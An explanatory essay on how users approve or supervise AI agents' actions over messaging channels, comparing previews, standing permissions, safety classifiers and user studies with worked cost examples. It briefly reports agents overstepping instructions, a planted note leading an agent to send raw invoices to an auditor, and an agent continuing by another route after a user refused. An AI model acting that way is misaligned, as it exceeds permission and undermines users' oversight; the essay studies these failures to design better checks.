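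OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps certain decisions for someone at the machine. Its agent can operate apps on a user's computer, but it can't approve the computer's security and privacy prompts or log in as an administrator. It also can't operate Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, because that could bypass Codex's security rules. OpenAI's limits apply to the agent, whereas Anthropic's apply to what a person can approve remotely.

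### What fits in the preview

Suppose the traveller will now leave on Saturday the 14th, one night later than planned, and the agent has written this email to the hotel:

> Hello, I have a room booked under the name Rivera for two nights. My flight home has changed, so I would like to stay one more night, until Saturday the 21st, if the same room is free. I would also like a late checkout if possible.

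The date is wrong, and "21st" begins at the 256th character. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.211 cut the preview of an action to 200 units of text (one for an ordinary letter, two for most emoji) and added an ellipsis. Even if the hotel's address and the formatting took up no space, the preview would have ended at "I would also like a late check". Everything up to that point is correct, so a traveller who read the whole preview would have had no reason to refuse.

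The rule for when a check is worth making includes d, the chance that the check catches the error. For this mistake, d was zero. Bank customers who miss a changed digit in a confirmation text could at least have seen it. The old version also sent a description of the action without shortening it, but a description such as "Send email to hotel" would not have shown the date.

Later versions relay each field of the action in full up to 3,500 characters, so the whole email would appear. For a longer field, the user gets the beginning and the end, with a marker between them giving the number of characters left out. Keeping the end matters because the destination may come last in a long command. An ellipsis wouldn't show how much is missing, but a user who sees that 2,000 characters were left out can leave the request open and read the rest at the computer. A wrong date in the middle of a very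 long document would still not show on the phone.

A field of 3,500 characters is roughly 600 words, or about 22 SMS messages. It would take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and commands are slower to read than prose. The higher limit therefore raises both d and c, the effort of checking. Someone standing in a queue may read only the first few lines before approving, which would be little better than the old preview.

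The newer versions also make the text harder to disguise. They neutralise invisible characters and characters that reverse the direction of text, which can make one file name look like another. They reduce each run of spaces or line breaks to a single space, so nobody can push a detail off the screen with blank lines. The drawback is that a thirty-line script arrives as one block of text.

Longer previews can also send more private material through the chat service. From version 2.1.234, Claude Code masks passwords and access keys that it recognises by their format. It never masks text containing the characters used in commands, file paths or web addresses, so a mask can't hide what the user is approving. But secrets without a recognisable beginning still reach the bridge unmasked, so a developer who wants the fullest possible preview has to accept some risk of exposing private material.

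### Reading, drafting and sending

OpenAI's Apple Messages plugin, released in August 2026, lets ChatGPT write to other people on behalf of the user, who gives instructions in ChatGPT's desktop app on a Mac. Claude Code's bridge instead lets the agent write to its own user.

ChatGPT's Apple Messages plugin can read and search iMessage, SMS and RCS (a newer replacement for SMS) conversations, and can prepare and send messages, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). By default, ChatGPT asks the user to approve the message and its recipients before sending. *OpenAI ChatGPT Adds Apple Messages Plugin for Mac Users* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) includes an example prompt that asks whether to send a message to "Book Club" and shows the draft, which mentions September 13 at 6pm, with a button to continue. For a short message, this lets the user check nearly everything that matters before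 approving it, although a group's name doesn't show who is in the group.

MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026) lists requests that OpenAI suggests, including one to check the user's calendar and offer a friend some times for dinner. That request involves reading, drafting and sending, and the user permits each in a different way.

Reading messages requires the broadest permission. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that users have to give ChatGPT several permissions on the Mac, including Full Disk Access, which opens protected files well beyond the Messages app. OpenAI told Sataua that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and does not build an index of them. But the Mac's permission covers the whole archive, so the narrower limit depends on ChatGPT keeping to it.

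A user who never lets ChatGPT send anything still reveals a lot to it. The Next Web's *OpenAI ships a Messages plugin that summarises who you talk to* points out that the plugin can analyse the user's whole message archive for whom they talk to and what about, which reveals far more than writing a text.

Claude Code's iMessage bridge needs Full Disk Access because it reads the file where the Mac stores messages. Someone who only wants to text instructions to themselves therefore gives a program access to all their conversations. The Mac's consent dialog shows the name of whichever app started the bridge, such as Terminal, so the user may not connect the request with Claude.

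When an agent drafts a message, it can mix in information from other conversations. A reply to one friend about dinner might mention why another friend can't come. This does no harm until the message is sent, and the send prompt gives the user a chance to remove the detail first.

When asked for permission to send a message, users can choose "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat", according to OpenAI's guide to the plugin, as reported by iClarified (2026). OpenAI warns that the second option removes the final review and suits only cases where the risk is acceptable.

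This standing permission limits who receives messages but not what the messages say. Suppose reading a prompt takes 5 cents' worth of attention, 0.5% of drafts to the user's partner contain a mistake, and the user would catch 80% of those mistakes. (All these figures are invented.) If the average mistake causes $2 of embarrassment, each prompt saves

0.005 × 0.8 × $2 = 0.8 cents

and standing permission makes sense. But if one mistaken message in 200 did $5,000 of damage, the average loss would rise to about $27, each prompt would save about 11 cents, and the user should keep the prompts. As with Yue's toy inbox, months of harmless texts would reveal little about that risk.

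OpenAI's general guide for connected apps, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, describes standing permissions based on the type of action instead of the recipient. ChatGPT can ask every time, read without asking, carry out low-risk actions without asking or, for some apps, do everything it supports without asking. The low-risk setting handles content better in principle, because it can treat a routine message and a disastrous one to the same person differently. But the system decides which actions are low-risk, and users may not notice when it misjudges one because no prompt appears.

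Turning off prompts can stop the Messages plugin from sending messages. According to iClarified, OpenAI lists a known issue in which a task set to full access may be unable to display the confirmation it needs before sending. This failure is safer than sending unreviewed messages.

Users also revoke the permissions to read and to send in different places. To make ChatGPT ask again before sending messages in a chat, the user opens "Computer use" in ChatGPT's settings, selects "Manage" next to Messages and removes the chat from the always-allowed list. ChatGPT can still read the chat until the user revokes Full Disk Access in the Mac's settings, a step that Proton, a privacy company, includes in its advice on the plugin. Someone who changed only the first setting might reasonably, but wrongly, think ChatGPT could no longer read the chat.

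### People who never agreed

All these prompts go to the person who installed the plugin. The other people in the conversations wrote much of what ChatGPT can now search, but they don't get a prompt and may not know that their messages can be searched.

Paul Walsh, a security expert, told Sataua that the integration was "one of the most dangerous things I have seen in technology" and compared it to spyware. Dave Richardson of Lookout, a mobile security company, thought the comparison "a little too strong", because spyware works without its victim's permission and the plugin is off by default. But his objection applies only to the user, because the friends in the conversation are not asked for permission.

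Freedom of the Press Foundation, which advises journalists on security, notes that a friend could always have taken screenshots of private messages and stored them with another company. On this view, AI worsens an old problem, which is whether to trust the friend. Walsh sees a difference between sharing a message and letting a third party into the conversation. The scale also differs, since a screenshot captures only what someone chose to copy, while an AI can search years of messages that both people have forgotten.

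Encryption protects an iMessage as it travels between devices, but the plugin reads it on the Mac after it has been decrypted. OpenAI told Sataua that the desktop app stores ChatGPT conversations on the computer by default. If the user chooses to save a conversation in the cloud, the friend's messages quoted in it are saved there too, and may affect what ChatGPT later stores in memory about the user.

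In some conversations, one person's decision to install the plugin could cause more than embarrassment. In *Is AI Reading Your Attorney-Client Text Message?*, the law firm Holland & Hart asks lawyers to consider what the plugin means for the confidentiality of texts with clients. Even if a lawyer doesn't install it, a client might do so on a Mac without thinking of the lawyer.

When an agent messages a friend under the user's name, in a thread the friend already knows, the friend is likely to assume the user wrote the message. The friend then extends their trust in the user to text that the user may have approved at a glance or, if the agent has standing permission, never seen. The approval prompt goes only to the user, so the friend would need a label on the message to know that an agent wrote it.

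### Agents that appear as contacts

An agent that people reach through a messaging app doesn't need access to their other conversations there. Poke, a personal agent that people text, works without that access. According to Gadget Hacks' *Third-Party AI Agent in iPhone Messages*, a new user enters a phone number on Poke's website and the agent appears as a contact in Messages, all in under a minute. On iPhones, Poke seems to use Apple's system for texting businesses, so it appears in the app much as a bank's support thread does.

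Entering a phone number lets Poke text the user, but most of what Poke can do comes from ready-made "recipes" for travel, finance, health, email and other tasks. The user taps to activate a recipe and, if it needs an outside service, authorises Poke to use that service. An agent with no access to the user's texts can therefore still have access to their email inbox. Poke's staff can see logs of what the agent does only if the user opts in through the account settings.

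Setting up Poke feels like adding a friend, and the thread looks the same whether the agent can read one calendar or manage several accounts. Deleting the thread wouldn't revoke the agent's access. Users can generally revoke it in the settings of each outside service, but they have to remember which services they connected.

Poke was largely absent from WhatsApp because Meta had blocked other companies' general-purpose chatbots in 2025. In September 2026, however, WhatsApp was testing a way for users to connect outside agents, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026). It was available to very few people, and only in some countries.

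A WhatsApp user in the test can add up to five agents, giving each a name and a photo. For each agent, WhatsApp creates a chat and an API key, a long password that one program uses to connect to another. The user copies the key into the service that runs the agent, and the agent can then read and answer messages in that chat. It can't access the user's contacts, media or other chats. Chats with agents aren't end-to-end encrypted, because the messages pass through a Meta service and the agent's developer can read them.

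The WhatsApp key gives full control over the agent, so someone who stole it could presumably write to the user as the agent. They could, for example, send a false request to approve a payment under a name and photo the user chose. With Claude Code, the main danger is that a stranger poses as the user and approves something. The user can reset the WhatsApp key from the chat, which should shut out anyone with the old one. But if the agent also has access to the user's email, resetting the key doesn't remove that access.

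| Product | What the user permits | Where to review or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's relay | Approved senders can allow or refuse one action at a time | The list of senders on the computer; the bridge also stays off unless the user turns it on for each session |
| Apple Messages plugin | Reading conversations; sending, either one message at a time or always to a chosen chat | ChatGPT's settings for sending; the Mac's settings for reading |
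| Poke | Texting the user; using each outside service the user authorises | Usually the outside service's own settings |
| WhatsApp's outside agents | Reading and answering messages in the agent's own chat | The agent's chat, where the user can reset the key |

By default, only Claude Code's bridge lapses before the next session. A Poke authorisation or "always allow" setting that the user has forgotten could stay in force for months.

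OpenAI now offers two kinds of access to messaging. The Messages plugin works among the user's conversations with other people, while a Dot, a personal agent that works in the background, has its own conversation with the user. *Your Google Messages chats are getting a ChatGPT upgrade* (Sood, 2026) reports that some US subscribers have been able to text Dots since October. A Dot can also text first, for example when a price drops.

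Dots can also buy things, but a text saying "yes" is not enough to approve a purchase. OpenAI's release notes, *Note de lansare* (2026), say that the user first reviews the merchant, the items, the total and the card, then authorises the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The scan is much better evidence of who approved the purchase than a reply from a phone number, but it doesn't show that the person read the details. The details may also leave out something important. If the agent were buying the $400 flight, the traveller would see the airline and the price, but might see the date only if the airline had put it in the name of the item.

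## Designing supervision across channels

A prompt to the traveller's phone protects them only if they would notice a bad booking and refuse it. In the rule for when a check is worth making, a designer can raise d, the chance that the check catches an error, or lower c, the effort it takes. Limiting what the agent can do lowers L, the loss from an uncaught error. These aims often conflict. A fuller message tends to raise both d and c, and fewer prompts take less effort but leave more actions unchecked.

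Researchers have tested several of these choices with users on web pages or in programming tools, so applying the results to text messages or phone calls is mostly inference.

### How often to ask

Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a 93% approval rate for prompts.

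A high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't paying attention. If 98% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98% of them. Planting a bad request is a better test, and Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of planted commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

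The drop from 17% to 5% could reflect approval fatigue or differences between the testers, because each tester saw only one planted command. Testers who click through everything also reach a fiftieth prompt sooner. None of the testers were working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a traveller using their own credit card.

If fatigue did cause the drop, asking less often could catch more errors, within limits. Suppose an agent asks only about its few riskiest actions, so that the user catches 17% of the dangerous ones they see instead of 5%. Asking less often then wins only if the dangerous action is among those few more than

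0.05 / 0.17 ≈ 29%

of the time. A simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points the same way: fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter. Its researchers assumed how quickly people tire, so it doesn't show where the balance lies.

Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action. Reports of problems can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, but they suggest that switched-off prompts are a common weak point. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users have at some time skipped all prompts or clicked "don't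 ask again" for commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than from trust in the agent.

New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that the share grows with experience. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Anthropic's analysis as reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They may be replacing approval in advance with watching and stepping in. That works for a programmer who can see the agent's output on the screen, but a traveller who gets one text when the job is finished learns about the work too late to step in.

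In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) looked for a middle way between asking users to check an agent's work at every step and asking only at the end. In a preliminary study, seven of eight people disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." When participants found a mistake, they usually traced it to its source, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the total time this process takes. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the model's checks.

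The benefit grows with the length of the job. If an agent has a 2% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps (an invented figure), the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

If the user checks every ten steps and catches a mistake at the next check, at most ten steps of work are lost. But the model measures loss in time, which isn't the main loss when the agent has emailed the wrong person or bought a non-refundable ticket. A check has to come before any step like that, even if none is scheduled then.

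### Letting rules or software decide

If the agent asks the user for approval less often, something else has to decide which actions to allow. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have by default sent risky actions to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it.

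The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it would have let through, so adding a human behind the classifier would have achieved very little in that setting.

The classifier did somewhat worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A classifier could likewise misread "Sort out my trip" as permission to spend $400.

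The company ran these tests on its own product, and they cover only coding. In October, Anthropic announced that the classifier would become the default in most of its apps, where the errors are different. Deleting a company's database is a bad idea whoever asks for it, but a ticket for Saturday the 21st is wrong only if the traveller wanted to fly on the 14th, and a classifier can't detect that unless the traveller has told the agent the date.

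In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared rules written by users with two other ways of supervising an agent. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day that included an airport trip. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants were asked to approve each action, some saw only the actions that a model had flagged, and some first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

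The people who set rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action individually (adjusted difference 20.1 percentage points, 95% CI 8.1 to 32.1). They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% for people who had to review all 18 actions.

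This is the opposite of what approval fatigue predicts, since the people with fewer prompts were more lenient. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone. Setting rules might also have made people feel that any request they still saw was probably fine, although Yan didn't test this. Part of the gap in approvals arose because people who had chosen "never" for private data no longer got those prompts, so only the others answered them. The assignment also wasn't fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone. Some participants may also have liked the idea of the lounge pass.

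Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so asking them how they felt would have missed the difference.

Another approach is to predict what the user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 205 US adults imagined training an assistant by deciding which data it could share with which tools. They could share or refuse each item, either always or just this once. On average they chose "always share" for 34% of requests and "never share" for 11%, but they were more careful in finance (22% and 17%) than in entertainment (56% and 3%).

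When asked for data the task didn't need, 97% of participants shared it at least once. They shared it about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed it was necessary.

Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.9% when it had no record of a person's choices, and 10.8 points higher when it had their answers to one to four earlier tasks.

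Approving everything would have scored 69%, because people had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test. So the model needs some history before it beats a blanket yes on accuracy, though a blanket yes would also share everything people wanted to keep private. At full accuracy, the model wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that people had refused and wrongly refused 14.8% of those they had allowed:

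0.152 × 2,319 ≈ 350 wrong grants, and 0.148 × 5,244 ≈ 780 wrong refusals

Wrongly refusing a request for data is irritating but fairly safe, because the user has to answer a question or the task stalls, whereas data given to a stranger can't be taken back. When the model answered only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left about three-quarters of requests to the user. It did worst on payment details, which a rebooking needs most, refusing 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed.

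The test included only "always" and "never" answers, so it left out cases where people wanted to decide each time. A model that predicts people's choices perfectly will also copy their habit of sharing too much.

### What to show

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one case, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note then leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no reason to refuse.

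Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, in one of four displays.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
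| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last two rows contain the same information, and the difference in unsafe approvals between them could be chance. Unsafe approvals fell much more between the short description and the fuller displays. The percentages won't carry over to ordinary use, because only 20 people used each display and half the requests were unsafe. But they do suggest that people would approve more unsafe requests from a one-line SMS than from a fuller display.

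The extra time can still be a good bargain. Going from the short description to the last display took about 17 more seconds, worth 9 cents to someone who values their time at $20 an hour, and raised the share of unsafe requests that people refused by 31 points. If a fuller display helped as much with the wrong Saturday, and 2% of bookings were wrong, it would save

0.02 × 0.31 × $400 ≈ $2.50

on the flight. On a $15 bus ticket it would save about 9 cents, and the traveller might as well have the short version.

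More detail doesn't help people catch a mistake that looks correct. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant that wrote a plan for each of six simulated tasks, then carried it out. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, correct each step as it happened, do both or do neither. Three of the plans had flaws. Among people who couldn't edit them, between 79% and 97% trusted the flawed plans, depending on the plan.

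One of these plans, for buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars, put both transactions in a single step, so the agent made only one of them. The task always failed when people couldn't edit the plan, and succeeded only 10 to 13% of the time when they could. A flawed plan didn't always fail, though. The researchers also marked down the plan for paying a credit card bill, but it led to the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened.

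Involving people did not make their trust better calibrated, and involving them in both planning and execution raised their workload. Editing made good plans slightly worse. Correcting the agent's steps helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could step in got the right result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who couldn't.

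He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and better models make different mistakes. But the lesson of the trip to Japan still applies to the rebooking. "Find a Saturday seat under $400, then book it" is a sound plan even if the agent then picks the wrong Saturday, so the traveller needs to see the seat the agent has chosen before it pays. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, perhaps more because they have changed their minds about what they want than because they have spotted errors.

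People want to see an action before it happens. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw for five tasks, including finding a deadline in a folder and emailing a professor. On a five-point scale, the students rated their wish for the agent to ask first at an average of 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for the other four tasks. Trust was also lowest for the email, at 3.10.

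All 20 participants objected that the agent had sent the email without a preview, although most thought the email was adequate or good. One pointed out having told the agent to send it, but still felt "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for being unhappy that the agent acted even though it did the job reasonably well.

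The researchers suspect the email stood out because it reached another person and couldn't be unsent. Choosing which coursework file to submit had higher stakes but caused no such reaction, since the students could look at the file before handing it in. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so disappointment may explain some of the drop in trust. People who want a prompt also don't always use it well. Yan's participants chose "ask" for most of their rules, then approved two-thirds of the excess.

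Fifteen of the 20 students asked for better previews and 13 for stronger confirmation prompts. Pochampally and colleagues propose previews before irreversible actions, separate permissions for each type of task, a visible record of side effects, and a clear distinction between advice and action. The record would have helped the eight students who were surprised to find that the agent had saved a schedule to their folder. Yan's rules, which were much like separate permissions, let through more excessive actions than asking every time did. Pochampally and colleagues haven't tested their proposals with users, and each has a drawback. Previews slow the agent down, elaborate permissions tempt people to allow everything, and people soon ignore a detailed log.

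Jang and Sundar propose three kinds of explanation, which are also untested. A process explanation describes what the agent will do, ideally before it starts: "I'll search three airlines and skip overnight connections." An uncertainty explanation covers what the agent has assumed or couldn't confirm, such as the refund terms. A coordination explanation covers how several agents reached a result. If one agent finds the fare and another confirms it from the same web page, their agreement adds very little evidence that the fare is correct, and the traveller should know that.

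A text message is too short to cover everything an agent did and everything it is unsure about. Jang and Sundar raise a similar problem with ChatGPT's agent mode, which showed so many steps that users could hardly review them. They suggest letting people choose which explanations they get and when. In an SMS about a $400 ticket, the uncertain refund terms probably deserve the space more than the search history does.

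*Let the Agent Do It?* proposes telling the user how easily they could undo the action. For example, "Free to cancel until midnight" is only 29 characters long and lets a traveller judge how much care the decision needs.

### Where to decide

The channel that suits a request may not suit its approval. Someone can ask for a flight by voice while walking to a meeting, then approve the booking on a screen ten minutes later. An agent that works across channels could handle small decisions in the current conversation and move expensive or irreversible ones to a format that shows more detail, such as a web page or an email draft.

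If the user has no screen to hand during a call, the agent can read back only the date and the price, pausing between them. This is short enough to remember, but it leaves out other details, here the airport and the refund terms. The dictation studies support the pauses. Nobody seems to have compared short and long read-backs for approving an agent's actions.

Standing permissions need to limit the agent's total actions as well as each individual action. "Rebook any cancelled flight for under $500" would let a malfunctioning agent buy three tickets. Changing the permission to "One rebooking, under $500, before Sunday" would prevent this if something outside the agent enforced it, such as a spending limit on the card. Some actions may be unsuitable for any standing permission. Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending secrets outside, so a user who wants to send them has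 to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

Rules based on categories can miss cases. When Yan had a model sort tools by what they do, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

The agent also needs a stop control that works without involving the model. Summer Yue's messages to OpenClaw showed the risk of relying on the right wording to stop an agent. An operator could offer a web page button that cuts off the agent's access to email and payments, or a phone number where pressing a key does the same.

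The table compares these choices. "Tested" means that people used the design or something close to it, though rarely on the channels discussed here.

| Design choice | What it mainly changes | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks at intervals during a long job | Less work to redo | Tested; saved time compared with one check at the end | Can come too late for irreversible steps |
| Automatic classifier | Catches more errors with less effort | Tested on coding commands by its developer | Can't know unstated wishes |
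| Rules written by the user | Fewer prompts | Tested; blocked less overreach than separate approvals | Most rules were "ask" |
| Predicted permissions | Fewer prompts | Tested on people's stated choices, not in use | Wrong grants can't be undone |
| Fuller display of the action and its history | Higher chance of catching an error | Tested; fewer unsafe approvals | About twice the time per decision |
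| Editing the plan | Could catch errors early | Tested; trust no better calibrated | More work, and sometimes a worse plan |
| Preview before sending | Higher chance of catching an error | Inferred from fuller displays and users' requests | Slower |
| Explanations of process, uncertainty and coordination | Directs attention to likely errors | Only proposed | Overload |
| Short spoken read-back | Less effort, less to remember | Inferred from dictation studies | Leaves out conditions |
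| Moving costly approvals to a fuller display | Higher chance of catching an error | Inferred from fuller displays | Delay; may need a second device |
| Spending caps and expiry dates | Smaller possible loss | Only proposed | More requests when a limit runs out |
| Independent stop control | Smaller possible loss | Inferred from the inbox incident | Someone has to notice in time |

### Delay, access and pressure to approve

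Moving an approval to a better display doesn't help if the seat has gone by the time the traveller sees it. The health assistants' answers were similarly delayed, for hours or days, when the experts were busy. Much of this problem goes away if the airline holds fares for a few hours. Otherwise, the agent needs an instruction for what to do if nobody answers. Doing nothing is the safer default for a purchase, though it might leave a stranded traveller at the airport overnight. Claude Code has a similar fallback for repeated blocks. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user, and it shuts down if there is no user to ask.

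Some people can't easily use a second screen because they have a basic phone, share a smartphone with their family, or find a web page harder to use than a call. A rule that every purchase over $100 needs approval in an app would shut them out of the service or push them to give their log-in to a relative, which is worse for security than a careful phone call. It makes more sense for the agent to limit the possible loss, for example by choosing a fare they can cancel, and to call back later with the same short read-back. A stop control should work from any phone for the same reason.

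People also feel pressure to approve requests, because refusing often means waiting or doing the job themselves, while approving takes one tap. Deadlines at work add to this, and the study of software practitioners lists delivery pressure among the reasons for repeated approvals. One person in that study had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Anthropic's classifier also prompts the agent to look for a safer way when it blocks an action. If a traveller answers "no" to a seat, the agent should find out whether they object to that seat, the price or the whole trip before it tries again.

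A detailed approval screen can also serve the operator more than the user. It records that the traveller saw the date and pressed "Approve", which the operator can cite if the traveller complains. But people miss many planted errors in these experiments, so a recorded approval is weak evidence of an informed choice. Operators would have more reason to prevent mistakes if they had to refund some of the ones users approved.

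### The $400 flight on four channels

The agent has found a seat for Saturday, and there is a 2% chance that it is wrong and the $400 is lost. The figures in this example are invented. The saving is p × d × L, and the last column shows that saving minus the effort of checking and any cost of delay.

| Channel and check | d | c | Average saving | Saving minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS: full date, time and price in one text | 0.6 | $0.50 | $4.80 | $4.30 |
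| WhatsApp: itinerary above the button | 0.9 | $1.00 | $7.20 | $6.20 |
| Phone call: short read-back of date and price | 0.7 | $1.50 | $5.60 | $4.10 |
| Email: full draft, read at once | 0.9 | $1.00 | $7.20 | $6.20 |
| Email: full draft, read that evening, with $8 for the likely rise in fare | 0.9 | $1.00 | $7.20 | −$1.80 |

The long read-back, with its $3.20 saving and $4 of effort, wasn't worth making. The short one saves

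0.02 × 0.7 × $400 = $5.60

for $1.50 of effort, so it is. The 0.7 could arise if 80% of the agent's errors were in the date or the price and the traveller caught seven-eighths of those. Against an agent that mostly got the refund terms wrong, the same read-back would be nearly useless.

On SMS, the agent should write "Sat 14th" where the traveller will see it and ask for a reply specific to that request. WhatsApp can show the whole itinerary, but its button makes it easy to approve without reading. If the traveller does that, d is close to zero, whatever value the table assumes. By email, the traveller is best off reading the draft immediately or having the airline hold the fare.

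If the caller has a screen, the agent can text the itinerary during the call and wait. Suppose this raises d to 0.9 and c to $2. The traveller then gains $5.20 instead of $4.10, but that difference hardly justifies refusing service to someone without a screen.

Checking bookings becomes less useful as agents improve. A spoken check is no longer worth doing once the agent gets fewer than about one booking in 187 wrong, because $1.50 / (0.7 × $400) is 0.54%. A check on a screen stays worthwhile until the error rate falls to about one in 360. Between those rates, a sensible traveller would read the itinerary on WhatsApp but let the same agent book by phone unchecked.

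Booking without a check has an expected loss of $8, so even a perfect, effortless check could save no more than that on average. A ticket with free cancellation for a day beats every check in the table except those on a full screen, provided it costs $3 more and the traveller reliably reads the airline's own confirmation that evening. It also works the same way on all four channels.
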